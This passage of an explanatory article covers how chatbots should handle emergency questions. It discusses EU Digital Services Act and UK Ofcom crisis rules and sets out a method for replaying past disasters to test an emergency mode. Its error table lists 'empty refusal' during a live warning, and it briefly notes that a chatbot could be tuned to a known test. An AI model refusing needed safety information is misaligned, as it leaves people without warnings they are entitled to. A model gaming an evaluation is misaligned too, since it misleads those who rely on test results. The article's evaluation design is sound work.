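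Restricting a chatbot to government statements is even riskier in war, because the authorities are among the combatants. Beaty reports that official government channels have posted AI-generated misinformation in recent conflicts, sometimes on purpose. A chatbot under this restriction also could not have used Factnameh's independent work on the Minab school strike.

Open answers can use all these sources, including a neighbor's post about a bridge, and only they can confirm a true warning before officials do. Spiro and Starbird hope their approach will let communicators admit their own uncertainty and recognize the information in a community's rumors, which is close to what a good open answer does.

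The objection is that a chatbot that has found one bad page can repeat it to everyone who asks, while a false rumor has to spread from person to person. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can go home, and it answers 99% of them correctly but gives the other 1% a false all-clear. If those 1,000 people all stay in danger, and each has a 20% chance of coming to harm, about 200 will be hurt.

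None of the three approaches works for every question, and a company doesn't have to choose just one.

| Question | Suitable approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the evacuation order still in force? | Official sources only | Only the issuer can end it |
| Has the bridge collapsed? | Open answer, with the doubt shown | A bystander may know first, and staying away costs little |
| Who was the gunman? | Refusal until there is confirmation | A false name can ruin a life, and police can publish a name if the public needs it |
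| What should I pack? | Normal answer | The advice does not change by the hour |

This arrangement fails if the authority behind an order can't be trusted at all. If a government insists that a poisoned town is safe, a chatbot that lets only the government declare it safe would repeat the lie. The chatbot should then quote the government's statement, attribute it, and show independent measurements beside it. The rule should limit when the chatbot itself can declare a place safe, but never require it to hide evidence of danger.

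### Who could require an emergency mode?

In the European Union, the main crisis rules are in the Digital Services Act. Article 36, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or significant parts of it. If a board of national regulators recommends action, the European Commission can order very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, take measures to limit any contribution, and report back. An order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

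The companies choose the measures themselves. The Commission can't require them to boost official information, although Beaty describes the mechanism as a way to make platforms do so. If the Commission finds a company's measures ineffective or disproportionate, it can make the company review them.

Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, which the Commission encourages companies to help write and test. According to Prighter, these can include prominently displaying information from authorities and giving each company a contact for crisis management. Eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that, as of November 2025, the Commission was preparing a protocol for major cases of information manipulation.

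Whether these articles apply to a chatbot depends on where it appears. In early 2026, the act covered generative AI only inside a designated platform or search engine, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks*. Google's AI summaries meet that condition because they are part of Google Search. Grok operates inside X, a designated platform, but in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, Yaşar (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the act's rules on systemic risk apply to Grok.

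The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The law is less clear when ChatGPT answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the designation does not appear to separate the product's functions, but that the legal status of plain chat, without search, remains open. They think plain chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. This matters in an emergency because an answer from memory about a flood that began an hour ago is the least reliable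 kind.

When the Commission proposed the crisis mechanism in 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* warned that it would allow far-reaching restrictions on free expression and access to information. The final article requires the actions to be strictly necessary and proportionate, and requires the Commission to publish each order. These limits help, as does the companies' freedom to choose their own measures, because a government that could order chatbots to quote only official sources could use that power to hide its own failures.

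Britain's newer rules, set by Ofcom, came into force on November 2, 2026, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running list of developments by the law firm Reed Smith. Ofcom hurried them through after the public disorder that followed the Southport murders in 2024. They cover large user-to-user services with at least a medium risk of certain harms, such as terrorism, hate and threats, and smaller services with a high risk. Each service should have a written crisis protocol and review its performance after a crisis. Large services should also open a direct line for the police during a crisis.

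These are recommendations. A company may use other measures if it can show they are equally effective, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* explains. Ignoring the code does not in itself make a company liable, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account where relevant.

A flood would rarely count as a crisis under these rules. Ofcom's definition requires a serious threat to public safety that is closely linked to a sharp rise in illegal content or content harmful to children. Full Fact and other organizations asked Ofcom to include events such as environmental disasters and pandemics, and to address misinformation on more kinds of service, including search and generative AI. Ofcom replied that the law behind its codes does not cover disasters without such a link, or misinformation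 that is neither illegal nor harmful to children. It also saw limited evidence that search services spread dangerous content as quickly as social networks do.

The measures cover generative AI only where it works as a user-to-user service, meaning one user can encounter what another has generated or shared. A private chat normally does not meet that definition. Grok's public replies come closer because they appear among users' posts on X.

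Ofcom accepted that acting fast in a crisis may lead to more moderation errors, according to Antoniou (2026) in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes*.

Neither set of rules would help a town like Brannock much. A flood in one valley does not threaten a significant part of the EU, and it would be over before the board of regulators could meet. Whether chatbots have an emergency mode for local disasters therefore depends on the companies.

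### Testing the mode on past emergencies

A company can test its mode by replaying an old emergency with only the information that was available at each moment.

1. Engineers collect the alerts, news pages and posts from the event and record when each became public.
2. They set a simulated clock and let the search return only material from before that time.
3. They ask the questions that people asked at the time, several times each, because a chatbot's answers vary.
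4. Graders compare the answers with what anyone could have known by then.
5. The engineers move the clock forward and repeat the test.

If someone asks about the Hawaii tsunami at 3:30 p.m., the search can return the 2:43 message, which raised the watch to a warning, but not the next message, issued at 3:51. The right answer is that a warning is in force and the first wave could arrive at about 7:17. An answer that the waves would do little damage should count as an error, even though events later supported it, because nobody could have known that at 3:30.

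Information published after an event can easily spoil the test. If a model was trained after July 2025, its training data probably includes how the tsunami ended. Engineers can check by asking the questions with search turned off and dropping any event whose outcome the model gives correctly. Recent events are safer, though each new model makes some of them unusable. Web pages that editors update in place, such as Aloha State Daily's, also reveal later information, so engineers need copies saved during the event.

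An archive can also make an emergency look more orderly than it was, because people delete false posts and a collection may start late, as the one from Boston did. A replay cannot show how people would have reacted to the chatbot's answers, or what would have happened once they began sharing them.

The test should also include ordinary days and near misses, because a chatbot that always raised the alarm would score very well if every test case were a disaster. Fadurudeen's replay avoided this problem by including places without an alert.

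Graders should count different errors separately, because the harm they do varies so much:

| Error | Example from Brannock |
|---|---|
| False all-clear | "You can go home" at 9:30 |
| Missing warning | No mention of the flood warning at 6:30 |
| Stale answer | At 7:30, the bridge collapse is still "unconfirmed" |
| Accepting a false rumor | "The sheriff has lifted the order" at 8:30 |
| Rejecting a true rumor | "The bridge is open" at 6:45 |
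| False or premature identification | Repeating the camper's name on Sunday morning |
| Empty refusal | "I can't discuss emergencies" while a warning is in force |
| Needless alarm | Telling people in a dry county to leave |
| Wrong switch | The mode starts late, covers the wrong towns or ends early |

A single accuracy score would hide these differences. Suppose that two versions of a chatbot each answer 1,000 replayed questions, with these invented results:

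| Error | Official sources only | Open answers | Cost of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False all-clear | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Needless alarm | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| Empty refusal | 200 | 20 | c |

The official-only version makes 211 errors and the open version 60. When errors are weighted by severity, the totals are 50 + 200c for the official-only version and 430 + 20c for the open one, where c is the weight of an empty refusal. The totals are equal when c is about 2.1. Below that, the official-only version is the better choice despite making more than three times as many errors. The company should set the weights before it sees the results, preferably with emergency managers, since it could otherwise pick the ones that favor its product.

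The worst errors should also be too rare for a small test to measure. If n independent answers contain no false all-clear, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. By Fadurudeen's final count, none of Stormwise's 66 answers was falsely reassuring, so the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers would need about 3,000 answers with no false all-clear. Answers about the same storm tend to share the same mistakes, so those 3,000 would have to come from many different emergencies.

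Chatbot companies, weather services and newsrooms could build a shared archive of timestamped alerts, pages and posts, so that no company has to collect them all alone. They could keep part of it secret so that nobody could tune a chatbot to the test.
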